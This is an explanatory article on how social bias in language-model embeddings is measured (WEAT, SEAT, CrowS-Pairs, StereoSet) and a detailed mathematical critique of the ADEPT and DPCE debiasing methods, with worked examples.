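# Bias in contextual embeddings as distance between group prototypes and neutral words, and how the word lists are chosen

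## How language models represent words, and how bias came to be measured by association

A language model is a program that computes how probable a piece of text is, given the text around it. It represents each word as a vector of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts those numbers until words that people use in similar ways have similar embeddings. Because people's writing reflects their associations as well as their grammar, the embeddings pick up both. In a widely used embedding trained on news articles, "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man". Since 2016, researchers have treated such differences in distance as a measurable form of social bias.

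One way to measure bias in a language model is to average its vectors for the words that name each of two groups, then check whether the two averages differ in their distances to words that should favour neither group. Yang and colleagues (2022) built a method for reducing bias on this idea in *ADEPT*. The result depends on which words researchers choose to represent the groups and which they choose as neutral. Most of the techniques and problems involved are older than this definition of bias.

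### One word, many vectors

The first widely used embeddings, such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), were static, meaning that each word had one vector regardless of the sentence it appeared in. That vector had to cover every use of the word, so the noun "man" had the same vector as the exclamation "man" and the verb in "man the station".

Later models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the whole input. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) illustrates the difference with "dog" in two sentences, one about a panda dog running along a road and the other about a dog with bacon on its back. A static embedding gives "dog" the same vector in both, while BERT gives it a different vector in every new sentence. Getting a single vector for "dog" from BERT therefore requires choosing a set of sentences and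 a rule for combining the results, usually an average.

Researchers must also choose which layer's vectors to use. The standard small version of BERT has twelve layers, stacked on an input layer whose vectors do not yet reflect the surrounding words. Each layer recomputes every vector in the sentence using information from the others. Ethayarajh found that a word's vectors become less alike across sentences, on average, towards the upper layers. After a correction for how similar all vectors are to begin with, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual embeddings, on average. Double meanings are not the main cause of this variation. Words like "the" and "of" vary among the most, apparently because they appear in so many different settings, and an unambiguous word such as "aunt" may still vary a good deal.

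BERT splits uncommon words into sub-word tokens, which many words share. This helps with rare names. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, expect a model to make reasonable sense of "Laquisha" from its resemblance to "Lakeisha" and "Keisha". But a word split into three tokens has three vectors at every layer, and the experimenter must average them or pick one. Rarer words are split more often, so this choice may affect one group's words more than another's.

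### Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance

Two measures of closeness recur in this literature. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between their end points,

$$\|u-v\|=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}.$$

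Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions, while cosine depends only on direction. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (10, 0) have the maximum cosine of 1 but are 9 units apart. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(*u*,*v*), so the two measures rank all pairs identically. Researchers often rescale static embeddings to length 1. Without that step, the choice of measure can change the result.

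Raw cosines from contextual models are also hard to interpret. Ethayarajh found that in almost every layer he examined, the vectors point in broadly the same direction. Two random words have a cosine of roughly 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers and close to 1 in its last layer. A similarity of 0.95 between two uses of a word is low if random words average 0.99. The bias measures below all compare one similarity with another, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

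### A direction for gender

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, began from an observation that most later work shares. "Nurse" being close to "woman" proves little, because "nurse" is also fairly close to "man"; all three are words for people. Unequal distances are what suggest bias. To capture gender as a whole, they took ten word pairs, such as she/he and daughter/son, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, so they applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction, *g*, explained most of the variation, and they treated it as the gender direction. The direct bias of an embedding is then the average overlap between *g* and a set *N* of neutral words:

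$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

The exponent *c* sets how much small overlaps count. With *c* = 1 and 327 occupations as the neutral words, the Google News embedding scored 0.08. To debias it, the researchers removed the component along *g* from the neutral words and adjusted the gendered pairs, so that "babysit" was equally far from "grandmother" and "grandfather".

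This method already depends on two hand-made inputs, the gendered word pairs and the neutral words. Some pairs also worked better than others. Crowd workers supplied words that are male or female by definition, and checking whether each word lay closer to "herself" or "himself" classified 93% of them correctly. The same check with "Mary" and "John" classified 75% correctly.

### WEAT: association between sets of words

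*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology. That test times people as they sort words into paired categories, on the theory that they sort faster when they already associate the categories in a pair. The paper's Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. The work appeared in *Science* in 2017, and WEAT became the field's standard starting point.

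The test needs four sets of words. In one version, *X* holds male names, *Y* female names, *A* career words ("salary", "office") and *B* family words ("wedding", "cousins"). Each name *w* gets a score for how much closer it lies to career than to family:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

If "John" had an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, its score would be 0.10. The effect size is the gap between the two sets of names, in units of the standard deviation across all of them:

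$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma_{X\cup Y}}$$

The barred terms are the average scores of the male names and of the female names, and *σ* is the standard deviation of all the scores. Zero means no difference, and 2 is the maximum. A permutation test reshuffles the names between the two sets many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large.

On GloVe vectors, the career and family test gave *d* = 1.81, and the test of flowers against insects, with pleasant and unpleasant words, gave 1.50. Both values are large, but their meaning depends on the denominator. If every male name scored 0.02 and every female name 0.01, *d* would be exactly 2. The effect size therefore reflects how cleanly the sets separate much more than how far apart they are.

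Measuring bias by association also does not separate prejudice from fact. With a related score, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues predicted the percentage of women in 50 American occupations from the word vectors alone, with a correlation of 0.90. An embedding can associate "nurse" with women because of a stereotype, because most nurses are women, or both.

WEAT's vocabulary is confusing because words that represent gender are targets in some tests and attributes in others. In the career test, male and female names are the "targets", and the career and family words are the "attributes". In the tests of mathematics or science against the arts, the male and female words are the attributes. *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* (2022) follows the second pattern, with he/she as attribute words and occupations as targets. Swapping the roles changes the denominator of *d* but not its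 numerator. From here on, an attribute is a group within a bias category, such as "female" within gender, and attribute words are the words that represent that group. Neutral words are the words compared with them, which the list maker believes should favour no attribute.

### SEAT: the same words in template sentences

WEAT requires one vector per word, which contextual models do not supply. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead inserted each word into templates such as "This is Katie.", "Jamel is here." and "There is love." The model turns each sentence into a vector, and the WEAT formula is applied to these sentence vectors. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). The templates carry as little meaning as possible, so that the inserted word should account for most of what the test measures.

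The career and family test measured much less bias in BERT than in GloVe. It gave 1.81 for GloVe words, but 0.21 for BERT with single words and 0.08 with sentences, and neither BERT result was statistically significant. May and colleagues warned against concluding from this that BERT was fairer, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence. Their other results support the warning, since two nearly identical tests, mathematics against arts and science against arts, gave p-values of 0.00001 and 0.14 on BERT's sentence vectors. They suspected that the sentence templates carried more meaning than intended, or that cosine was the wrong measure for these models.

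The choice of vector may be another cause. For BERT, SEAT uses the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence, which represents the whole sentence. Other researchers used the vector of the word inserted into the sentence. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) note in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* that such choices can give vastly different results. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) put WEAT's word lists into templates and based their scores on the probabilities that BERT assigned to the words, instead of on cosine similarity.

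### CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet: scoring whole sentences

The two benchmarks that debiasing papers most often report also use probabilities. American crowd workers wrote the sentences for both, which express or contradict stereotypes.

CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences across nine types of bias. The sentences in a pair differ only in the words that identify the group. One pair describes a discovery that nobody would expect from a "female astrophysicist", and its twin has "male". To score a sentence, Nangia and colleagues hide the shared words one at a time and add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to them:

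$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid U_{\setminus u_i}, M)$$

Here *U* is the set of shared words and *M* the words that differ. The group words stay visible because "John" is more common in text than "Shaniqua" and would otherwise score higher for that reason alone. The benchmark's result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence scores higher, with 50 as the ideal. BERT scored 60.5 overall, 58.0 on gender and 71.4 on religion.

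The religion score is based on 105 pairs. With so few pairs, a model that picked at random would score between about 40 and 60 in 19 out of 20 tests, so an improvement of a few points after debiasing may be noise.

StereoSet keeps the group fixed and varies what the text attributes to it. One item reads "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft" (stereotype), "determined" (anti-stereotype) and "fish" (nonsense). Other items offer a choice of following sentence. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, compute two percentages for each group term and average them over the terms. The language modelling score, LMS, is how often the model ranks a meaningful option above the nonsense one, and 100 is ideal. The stereotype score, SS, is how often it ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype, and 50 is ideal. The idealized CAT score, ICAT, combines them:

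$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}$$

BERT's base version scored 85.4 for LMS and 58.3 for SS on the test set. Its ICAT is 85.4 × 41.7 / 50, or 71.2, where 41.7 is the smaller of SS and 100 − SS. LMS matters because a model that guesses at random has a perfect SS of 50, and a clumsy debiasing method can reach 50 by damaging the model. For example, RoBERTa's base version had a near-perfect SS of 50.5 but an LMS of only 68.2, so its ICAT of 67.5 was below BERT's.

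Both datasets have serious faults. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) inspected samples of each and judged only 3% of CrowS-Pairs items, 6% of StereoSet's single-sentence items and none of its two-sentence items to be free of problems. Even when they ignored basic errors such as bad spelling, none of these shares exceeded 10%. They also found no clear justification for treating a score of 50 as unbiased, and no test of statistical significance in either benchmark's scoring.

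### Where these tools stand now

This work dates from 2016 to 2021 and was built for models that are small by present standards. Researchers still use some of it. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) treats StereoSet as foundational, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes CrowS-Pairs as usable with models that generate text from left to right, as today's chatbots do. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both datasets but cautions that they give only a partial picture.

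Measures computed from the vectors themselves have fared worse. Delobelle and colleagues compared the available metrics and found that many were incompatible with one another and depended heavily on the templates, the word lists and the choice of embedding. They advised avoiding embedding-based metrics and measuring fairness in the task the model will perform. Their findings directly challenge defining bias as distance between group averages, which requires all three choices.

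Developers can also test a finished model by its answers. Anthropic's system cards list a test of political even-handedness and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Some of the benchmark's questions are about people from different social groups and don't give enough information to settle the answer, which tests whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Neither test requires access to the model's vectors.

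## The ADEPT experiment: bias as a difference between group prototypes

ADEPT reduces bias in a language model without changing the model's own weights. Yang and colleagues call a group's average vector its prototype, and they define bias as "the difference between attribute prototypes relative to neutral words". They trained a small add-on to BERT to reduce a numerical measure of this difference, then checked whether scores on the bias benchmarks improved. They used the large version of BERT, which has 335 million parameters in 24 layers and represents each token with 1,024 numbers.

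### From word lists to prototypes

ADEPT needs a list of words for each group and a list of neutral words. Each male word has a female counterpart at the same position in the other list. The slides for *ADEPT* give a small example, with "uncle", "father" and "brother" as male words, "aunt", "mother" and "sister" as female words, and "engineer", "scientist", "teacher" and "librarian" as neutral words. "Parent" can't go on either group list because it fits both groups. For the experiment, the researchers took their gender pairs and neutral words from earlier papers.

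They then collected sentences containing these words from a corpus of news commentary. These sentences are varied and show the words in real text, unlike SEAT's near-empty templates. The gender experiment had 44,683 sentences for each group and 20,710 for the neutral words.

After running each sentence through BERT, the researchers extract the listed word's vector at each layer. If BERT has split the word into several tokens, they average the tokens' vectors. Then they average all the vectors for a group's words to get that group's prototype:

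$$e^{a}=\frac{1}{|E^{a}|}\sum_{x\in E^{a}}x$$

Here *E*<sup>a</sup> is the set of vectors collected for the words of group *a*. The effects of individual sentences are meant to cancel out over thousands of sentences. The neutral words keep separate vectors, because the next step compares them with one another.

### From distances to a score

For each group, ADEPT works out how the group's closeness divides among the neutral words. If *n*<sub>j</sub> is the vector of neutral word *j*, its share is

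$$p_{j|a}=\frac{\exp\left(-\|e^{a}-n_j\|^2/2\rho^2\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(-\|e^{a}-n_k\|^2/2\rho^2\right)}$$

The numerator is the height of a bell curve centred on the prototype. It equals 1 at the prototype and falls towards 0 as the neutral word gets farther away. The constant *ρ* sets the width of the curve. The paper's text gives the curve's covariance as *ρ* times the identity matrix, but the formula implies *ρ*² times the identity matrix. The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all the neutral words, so the shares sum to 1.

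This formula comes from stochastic neighbor embedding, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding with Gaussian and Student-t Distributions* (2020) explains that the technique places a bell curve around every point and uses it to calculate the probability that another point is its neighbour. ADEPT's bias score places curves only around the prototypes and counts only the neutral words as possible neighbours.

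Each group now has a probability distribution over the same neutral words, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two such distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_j P_j\log_2\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j Q_j\log_2\frac{Q_j}{M_j},\qquad M_j=\tfrac12(P_j+Q_j)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no overlap, and swapping the groups does not change it. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses it to compare a model's next-word probabilities after a prompt that conveys a user's identity with those after a neutral prompt.

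ADEPT's bias score adds up the divergences for every pair of groups:

$$L_{\text{bias}}=\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JS}\left(P^{a(i)}\,\|\,P^{a(j)}\right)$$

With two genders there is one divergence to compute, and with three religions there are three.

### A worked example

Suppose vectors have two coordinates instead of 1,024 and *ρ* = 1. The male prototype is at (1, 0) and the female prototype is at (−1, 0). The neutral words are "engineer" at (0.5, 1), "teacher" at (0, 1) and "nurse" at (−0.5, 1). The squared distance from the male prototype to "engineer" is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, and the bell curve's height at that distance is exp(−1.25/2), or 0.535. The other entries are calculated the same way.

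| Neutral word | Squared distance from male | Height of curve | Male share | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 1.25 | 0.535 | 0.487 | 0.179 |
| teacher | 2.00 | 0.368 | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| nurse | 3.25 | 0.197 | 0.179 | 0.487 |

The female shares are the male ones in reverse order, because the layout is symmetrical. The midpoint distribution *M* is about (0.333, 0.334, 0.333). By the same symmetry the two halves of the divergence are equal, so it is enough to compute one side in full:

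$$0.487\log_2\frac{0.487}{0.333}+0.334\log_2\frac{0.334}{0.334}+0.179\log_2\frac{0.179}{0.333}\approx 0.267+0-0.160=0.107\text{ bits}$$

"Teacher" adds nothing, since both groups give it the same share. All of the measured bias comes from "engineer" and "nurse".

This score can reach zero in more than one way. "Engineer" and "nurse" could both move to the vertical axis, leaving male and female as far apart as before, or the two prototypes could merge at the origin, erasing the difference between them. Both outcomes give the same bias score, so something else has to keep the model from losing the difference between "aunt" and "uncle".

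### Training the prompt

For that purpose ADEPT adds a second term, and the full quantity that training minimises is

$$L=L_{\text{bias}}+\lambda L_{\text{representation}}$$

The representation term penalises departures from the original model. Ideally, it would compare every word's relative distances to every other word before and after debiasing. That takes too long to compute, so the researchers used a faster version that compares the debiased model's vectors directly with the original ones. This version is stricter because it also penalises rotating all the vectors together, which would change the vectors but preserve their relative distances.

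ADEPT sets *λ* to 7/3, which gives the bias term 30% of the total weight and the representation term 70%. These percentages don't show which term dominates in practice, because the two terms may differ greatly in size.

Training keeps BERT's weights frozen and adjusts only a prompt, which here means a set of vectors that correspond to no actual words but influence how BERT processes the input. The prompt is 40 tokens long and has 1.97 million trainable numbers, about 0.6% as many as BERT. The prompt changes every vector in every sentence, so the prototypes have to be recomputed after each adjustment. Removing the prompt restores the original model.

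Papers use the term "prompt tuning" for different things. In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) reserve it for methods that add trainable vectors only to the model's input. They use "prefix tuning" for methods that add them inside the attention layers, as extra "keys" and "values" (the vectors through which tokens exchange information). ADEPT is prefix tuning by these definitions, because its reported 1.97 million parameters match 40 keys and 40 values in each of 24 layers, with 1,024 numbers per vector (1,966,080 in total). Forty input vectors of that size would have only 40,960 parameters.

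Xie and Lukasiewicz found that prompt tuning suited GPT-2 better than BERT, which is probably not evidence against ADEPT. They also found that adapters, small trainable modules inserted between a model's layers, were consistently the most effective of the three methods they compared for reducing gender bias. They trained on text with the gender words swapped instead of using a prototype loss, so their comparison is relevant to ADEPT's use of prompt tuning but not to its definition of bias.

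### Differences that leave the score unchanged

Suppose that the squared distance from the female prototype to every neutral word grows by the same amount *c*. Writing *d*<sub>j</sub> for the original distances, the new shares are

$$\frac{e^{-(d_j^2+c)/2\rho^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_k^2+c)/2\rho^2}}=\frac{e^{-c/2\rho^2}\,e^{-d_j^2/2\rho^2}}{e^{-c/2\rho^2}\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/2\rho^2}}=\frac{e^{-d_j^2/2\rho^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/2\rho^2}}$$

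The factor containing *c* cancels, so the shares do not change. A group can therefore be far from every neutral word and still score zero when compared with a group that is close to them.

Adding a third coordinate illustrates this. The neutral words and the male prototype stay where they were, at height 0, and the female prototype goes directly above the male one, at (1, 0, 10). The male prototype is 1.1, 1.4 and 1.8 units from "engineer", "teacher" and "nurse", while the female prototype is more than 10 units from each. But the female prototype's squared distance to each word is exactly 100 more than the male prototype's, so the divergence is zero.

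Lee and Verleysen (2011), in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, derived this property for the original technique and counted it as a strength. In high-dimensional data, distances tend to bunch around a large common value, and removing that value leaves the differences that make a good picture. The property is less clearly a strength for measuring bias, because the common value may be what a researcher needs to know. A model that places women far from all occupations and men close to all of them is surely biased in some way. The same problem could arise with religion, since the ADEPT experiment found that Christian words lay closer to the neutral words than Jewish or Muslim ones did.

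No other kind of change has this effect. A lemma in *AutoTool* (2025), a paper about how AI agents choose tools, proves that two sets of shares computed in this way are identical only if their inputs differ by a constant. This makes it possible to work out exactly when the bias score is zero. With *m* and *f* for the male and female prototypes, expanding the squares gives

$$\|m-n_j\|^2-\|f-n_j\|^2=\|m\|^2-\|f\|^2-2\,(m-f)\cdot n_j$$

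The score is zero when the left-hand side is the same for every neutral word. Only the last term on the right depends on the word, so (*m* − *f*)·*n*<sub>j</sub> must be the same for all of them. This means the neutral words must all have the same position along the line from female to male. In the worked example, this product is 1 for "engineer", 0 for "teacher" and −1 for "nurse".

ADEPT's definition of bias is closer to earlier work than Yang and colleagues suggest. They treat word vectors as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, and present this as an improvement on methods that remove bias along straight directions, such as Bolukbasi and colleagues' 2016 method. But the logarithm of the ratio between a neutral word's male and female shares is (*m* − *f*)·*n*<sub>j</sub>/*ρ*² plus a constant, which varies linearly with the word's vector, *n*<sub>j</sub>. For two groups, ADEPT's score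 therefore mostly measures how widely the neutral words spread out along a gender direction.

The score measures the neutral words' spread, not their position, which matters when choosing them. If the three occupations move to (0.9, 1), (0.9, 2) and (0.9, 3), they are all much closer to male than to female, but they lean towards male equally, so the score is zero. A list of only jobs that the model associates with men could therefore look almost unbiased, and adding "nurse" would expose the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues' direct bias would detect this lean without "nurse", because it scores each word's own overlap with the gender direction.

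A list of 200 neutral words imposes at most 199 conditions on the difference between the prototypes, which leaves at least 825 of BERT's 1,024 dimensions in which the male and female prototypes can differ freely. This freedom is an advantage because the model can still represent aunts as women, provided that doing so doesn't separate engineers from nurses. But the paper also describes the bias term as pushing paired words closer together, which the formula does not require.

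The paper's t-SNE plots show male and female words in separate clusters before debiasing and side by side afterwards, but they can't establish whether the words moved closer. t-SNE is a descendant of stochastic neighbor embedding and uses the same formula for closeness in the original data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that strongly and weakly separated data can produce identical t-SNE plots, and that the plots cannot show extreme outliers. They traced the first result to the same cancelling constant. A group that had moved far from everything else could therefore look well integrated in both the score and the plot.

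### The choice of ρ

The width *ρ* determines how large a difference in distance must be before it affects the score. In the worked example, changing *ρ* alone gives these results:

| *ρ* | Male shares (engineer, teacher, nurse) | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.806, 0.180, 0.015 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.487, 0.334, 0.179 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.372, 0.339, 0.290 | 0.0074 |
| 15 | 0.334, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.0000024 |

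If the curve is narrow, nearly all of a group's closeness is assigned to the nearest neutral word, and the rest of the list has little effect. A wide curve gives every word about the same share, so the bias seems to vanish.

ADEPT uses *ρ* = 15. This is less extreme than it looks in the table, because vectors with 1,024 coordinates are likely to be much farther apart than the points in the example. With *ρ* = 15, two neutral words whose squared distances from a prototype differ by 450 have shares in a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. If their squared distances differ by 45, their shares differ by about 10%.

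The score depends on the size of *ρ* relative to the distances. Doubling *ρ* has the same effect as halving every coordinate, so a model could cut its score from 0.107 to 0.0074 by shrinking all the coordinates, without making "engineer" any less lopsided. The representation term also serves to prevent this. Because the score depends on scale, scores from different models, or from different layers of one model, aren't comparable unless someone adjusts *ρ* for each. Stochastic neighbor embedding avoids this problem by fitting a separate width to each point, as Lee and Verleysen describe, whereas ADEPT uses one width for all points.

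### What the averaging discards

A prototype is a single point, so it doesn't show how the words in a group differ, and opposite stereotypes about different women can cancel. Suppose every male word is at the origin, "mother" is at (−1, 0) and "aunt" is at (1, 0). "Mother" then favours "nurse" as strongly as the female prototype did in the worked example, and "aunt" favours "engineer" just as strongly. Their average, the female prototype, is at the origin with the male words, so the score is zero.

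Measuring the distance from each individual vector and then averaging the squared distances wouldn't help. For any neutral word *n*,

$$\frac{1}{|E^a|}\sum_{x\in E^a}\|x-n\|^2=\|e^a-n\|^2+V^a$$

where *V*<sup>a</sup> is the spread of the group's vectors around their own average. The spread is the same for every neutral word, so it is one more constant that cancels. To detect differences within a group, a researcher would have to compute shares for each word separately and compare those.

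A prototype may lose much of the information in the embeddings it averages. It replaces the vectors of many words with one, and Ethayarajh found that one fixed vector captures little of the variation in even a single word's embeddings. Averaging removes only the effects of context that vary randomly from sentence to sentence. If news articles describe women in different settings from men, that difference remains in the prototypes however many sentences are averaged.

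### Gender results on BERT-large

*ADEPT* reports the following scores for the original model, the model with the trained prompt, and a version in which the researchers retrained BERT's own weights with the same loss. A positive SEAT score means bias in the stereotypical direction, with male closer to career, mathematics or science.

| Test | Original | ADEPT | Retrained weights | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
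| SEAT: career and family | 0.369 | 0.120 | 0.328 | 0 |
| SEAT: mathematics and arts | 0.418 | −0.571 | −0.270 | 0 |
| SEAT: science and arts | −0.259 | 0.132 | −0.140 | 0 |
| CrowS-Pairs: gender | 55.73 | 48.85 | 52.29 | 50 |
| StereoSet gender: stereotype score | 59.66 | 56.02 | 57.11 | 50 |
| StereoSet gender: language modelling score | 86.34 | 84.65 | 86.01 | 100 |
| StereoSet gender: combined score (ICAT) | 69.66 | 74.46 | 73.77 | 100 |

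These scores come from prompts trained for different lengths of time. For CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the researchers stopped training after 500 steps because both benchmarks need BERT's original component for predicting hidden words, which works best if the vectors have changed little. For SEAT, they used a prompt trained for 10 epochs. So the table doesn't show that any single version of ADEPT does well on everything, and a heavily trained prompt might score worse on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

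The SEAT results are mixed. The career association shrank by two thirds. The mathematics association went from 0.418 towards men to 0.571 towards women, which is worse by the paper's standard that a smaller absolute value is better. The science association went from slightly anti-stereotypical to slightly stereotypical. Across the three tests, the average absolute value fell from 0.349 to 0.274. Retraining the weights lowered it further, to 0.246, although the paper concludes that this version failed to beat the prompt.

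The loss is lowest when the groups are equal, so it does not push the model to overshoot like this. The most likely explanation is that SEAT measures something else, since it uses different words in different sentences and compares directions, whereas ADEPT compares distances.

The paper's results also lack p-values, so it is unclear which of these effects differ from chance. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) treats a SEAT result as evidence of bias only when p is below 0.05, and judges the test ineffective for BERT. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports an average gender effect of 0.621 for the smaller BERT, which falls to 0.477 after training on gender-swapped text. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) starts from the same 0.621 but reports that the same type of training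 raises it to 0.722. When two papers report opposite effects for a standard method, a drop from 0.369 to 0.120 in one experiment is weak evidence.

The CrowS-Pairs improvement is less convincing than it looks because the benchmark has only 262 gender pairs. The scores correspond to 146 stereotypical choices before debiasing and 128 after. A model choosing at random would score between about 44% and 56% in 19 out of 20 tests. Both results fall inside that range, so this test does not clearly show that the original BERT-large was biased. Comparing which pairs changed would be more sensitive, but the paper gives only the totals.

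For StereoSet's gender score, the researchers kept only items about six words that were rare in the training sentences, including "groom" and "stepmother". This is a good way to check whether the effect extends beyond the most familiar words, but it left only 149 examples, so a fall of 3.6 points amounts to about five of them.

The paper hardly discusses its strongest result, a drop in the stereotype score from 58.24 to 55.44 on 5,770 StereoSet examples covering race, religion and profession as well as gender. The language modelling score barely changed, from 84.16 to 83.88. With that many examples, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the prompt had been trained on gender words, so closing the gap between the male and female prototypes cannot fully explain the drop. The prompt may have weakened the model's associations more generally.

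Ordinary language ability held up well. The researchers retrained the models on four small tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. When they trained BERT and the prompt together, accuracy rose on three tasks and fell by 0.1 points on the fourth. Some of these gains are tiny. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the rise from 69.3 to 69.7 is one more correct answer out of 277.

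### Running the loss in reverse

In their ethics statement, Yang and colleagues point out that someone could use the same loss to make a model more biased, by training a prompt to maximize the differences between the groups' distances from the neutral words. They expect that this would degrade the embeddings and so be ineffective for causing harm on purpose, but they offer no experiment to support this.

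The work of Li and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this reply. Their debiasing method first amplifies bias by training a prompt on a frozen model to push sentences about men and women apart, then trains the model to bring them back together. They too were concerned that pushing the sentences apart would damage the embeddings, so they added a penalty for leaving the range of the original data. After both stages, the model had a language modelling score of 84.44, against 84.17 for the original. This doesn't show how well a model works while its bias is amplified, but it does suggest that developers can limit the damage.

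ADEPT's representation term is already a safeguard of that kind, because it would keep penalising changes to the original vectors if someone reversed only the bias term. The bias term also can't grow without limit, because the divergence between two groups never exceeds 1 bit. A reversed loss would not target a particular stereotype. It rewards any difference between the groups, so it might tie "engineer" to women and "nurse" to men. A malicious developer who wanted a specific prejudice would find it simpler to train on text that expresses it.

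## The DPCE experiment: removing group information word by word

Yang and colleagues' baseline for ADEPT is a method from Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), which they call DPCE after the paper's title, *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*. DPCE has a stricter aim than ADEPT. Under ADEPT's definition, a model is unbiased if male and female words have the same relation to "engineer". DPCE trains the model until "engineer" has no relation to either.

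### How DPCE works

DPCE also needs attribute words, neutral words, and sentences from news commentary that contain them. The researchers left out sentences with more than one attribute word or more than one neutral word, and were left with almost four times as many sentences for male words as for female ones.

ADEPT averages a whole group into one prototype, but DPCE gives each attribute word *a* its own average vector, *v*<sub>i</sub>(*a*), at each layer *i* of the model. The average covers all the sentences that contain the word. "Aunt" and "mother" therefore have separate averages, so opposite stereotypes about them can't cancel as they can in ADEPT's prototype. Neutral words keep a separate vector for every sentence. The bias loss at layer *i* is

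$$L_i=\sum_{t}\sum_{x\in\Omega(t)}\sum_{a}\left(v_i(a)\cdot E_i(t,x)\right)^2$$

Here *t* runs over the neutral words and *a* over the attribute words of both genders, Ω(*t*) is the set of sentences containing *t*, and *E*<sub>i</sub>(*t*,*x*) is the vector of *t* at layer *i* in sentence *x*. An inner product is zero when two vectors are at right angles, so the loss reaches zero only when the vector for every occurrence of every neutral word is at right angles to the vector of every attribute word.

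A model could also reach zero by shrinking all its vectors to nothing. To prevent this, a second term penalises departures from the original model, marked "pre":

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\sum_{x\in\mathcal{A}}\sum_{w\in x}\sum_{i}\left\|E_i(w,x)-E_i^{\text{pre}}(w,x)\right\|^2$$

The set 𝒜 contains only the sentences with attribute words. ADEPT's representation term also covers the sentences with neutral words, and this difference may explain one of the results below.

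The full loss is *αL*<sub>i</sub> + *βL*<sub>reg</sub>, where *α* and *β* sum to 1. Kaneko and Bollegala tried values in steps of 0.1 and chose *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 0.8. They also tried applying the bias loss to the first layer, the last layer or all layers, and to the neutral word alone or to every word in its sentence. They judged that applying it to the neutral word alone in all layers worked best, and the results below are for that version. Unlike ADEPT's prompt, DPCE changes the model's own weights.

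### No relation, or the same relation

A little algebra shows what DPCE removes. Take a matched pair such as "uncle" and "aunt", and let *s* be the midpoint of their vectors and *g* half the difference, so that "uncle" is *s* + *g* and "aunt" is *s* − *g*. For a neutral word *n*, the pair contributes

$$\left((s+g)\cdot n\right)^2+\left((s-g)\cdot n\right)^2=2(s\cdot n)^2+2(g\cdot n)^2$$

The *g* term measures how far *n* leans towards one gender. The *s* term measures what *n* has in common with both words, including things unrelated to gender, such as referring to a person.

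Suppose vectors have two coordinates, a horizontal one for gender and a vertical one for everything that "uncle" and "aunt" share. "Uncle" is at (1, 1), "aunt" at (−1, 1), "engineer" at (0, 1) and "nurse" at (0, 2). Neither occupation leans towards a gender. Each is equally far from "uncle" and "aunt", so ADEPT's bias score is zero, but DPCE's loss is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. Bringing that loss to zero without moving "uncle" and "aunt" would require moving both occupations to the origin, the only point in the plane at right angles to both gendered words. A real model has hundreds of dimensions, so "engineer" can keep much of its meaning, but it still has to lose whatever it shares with "uncle" and "aunt".

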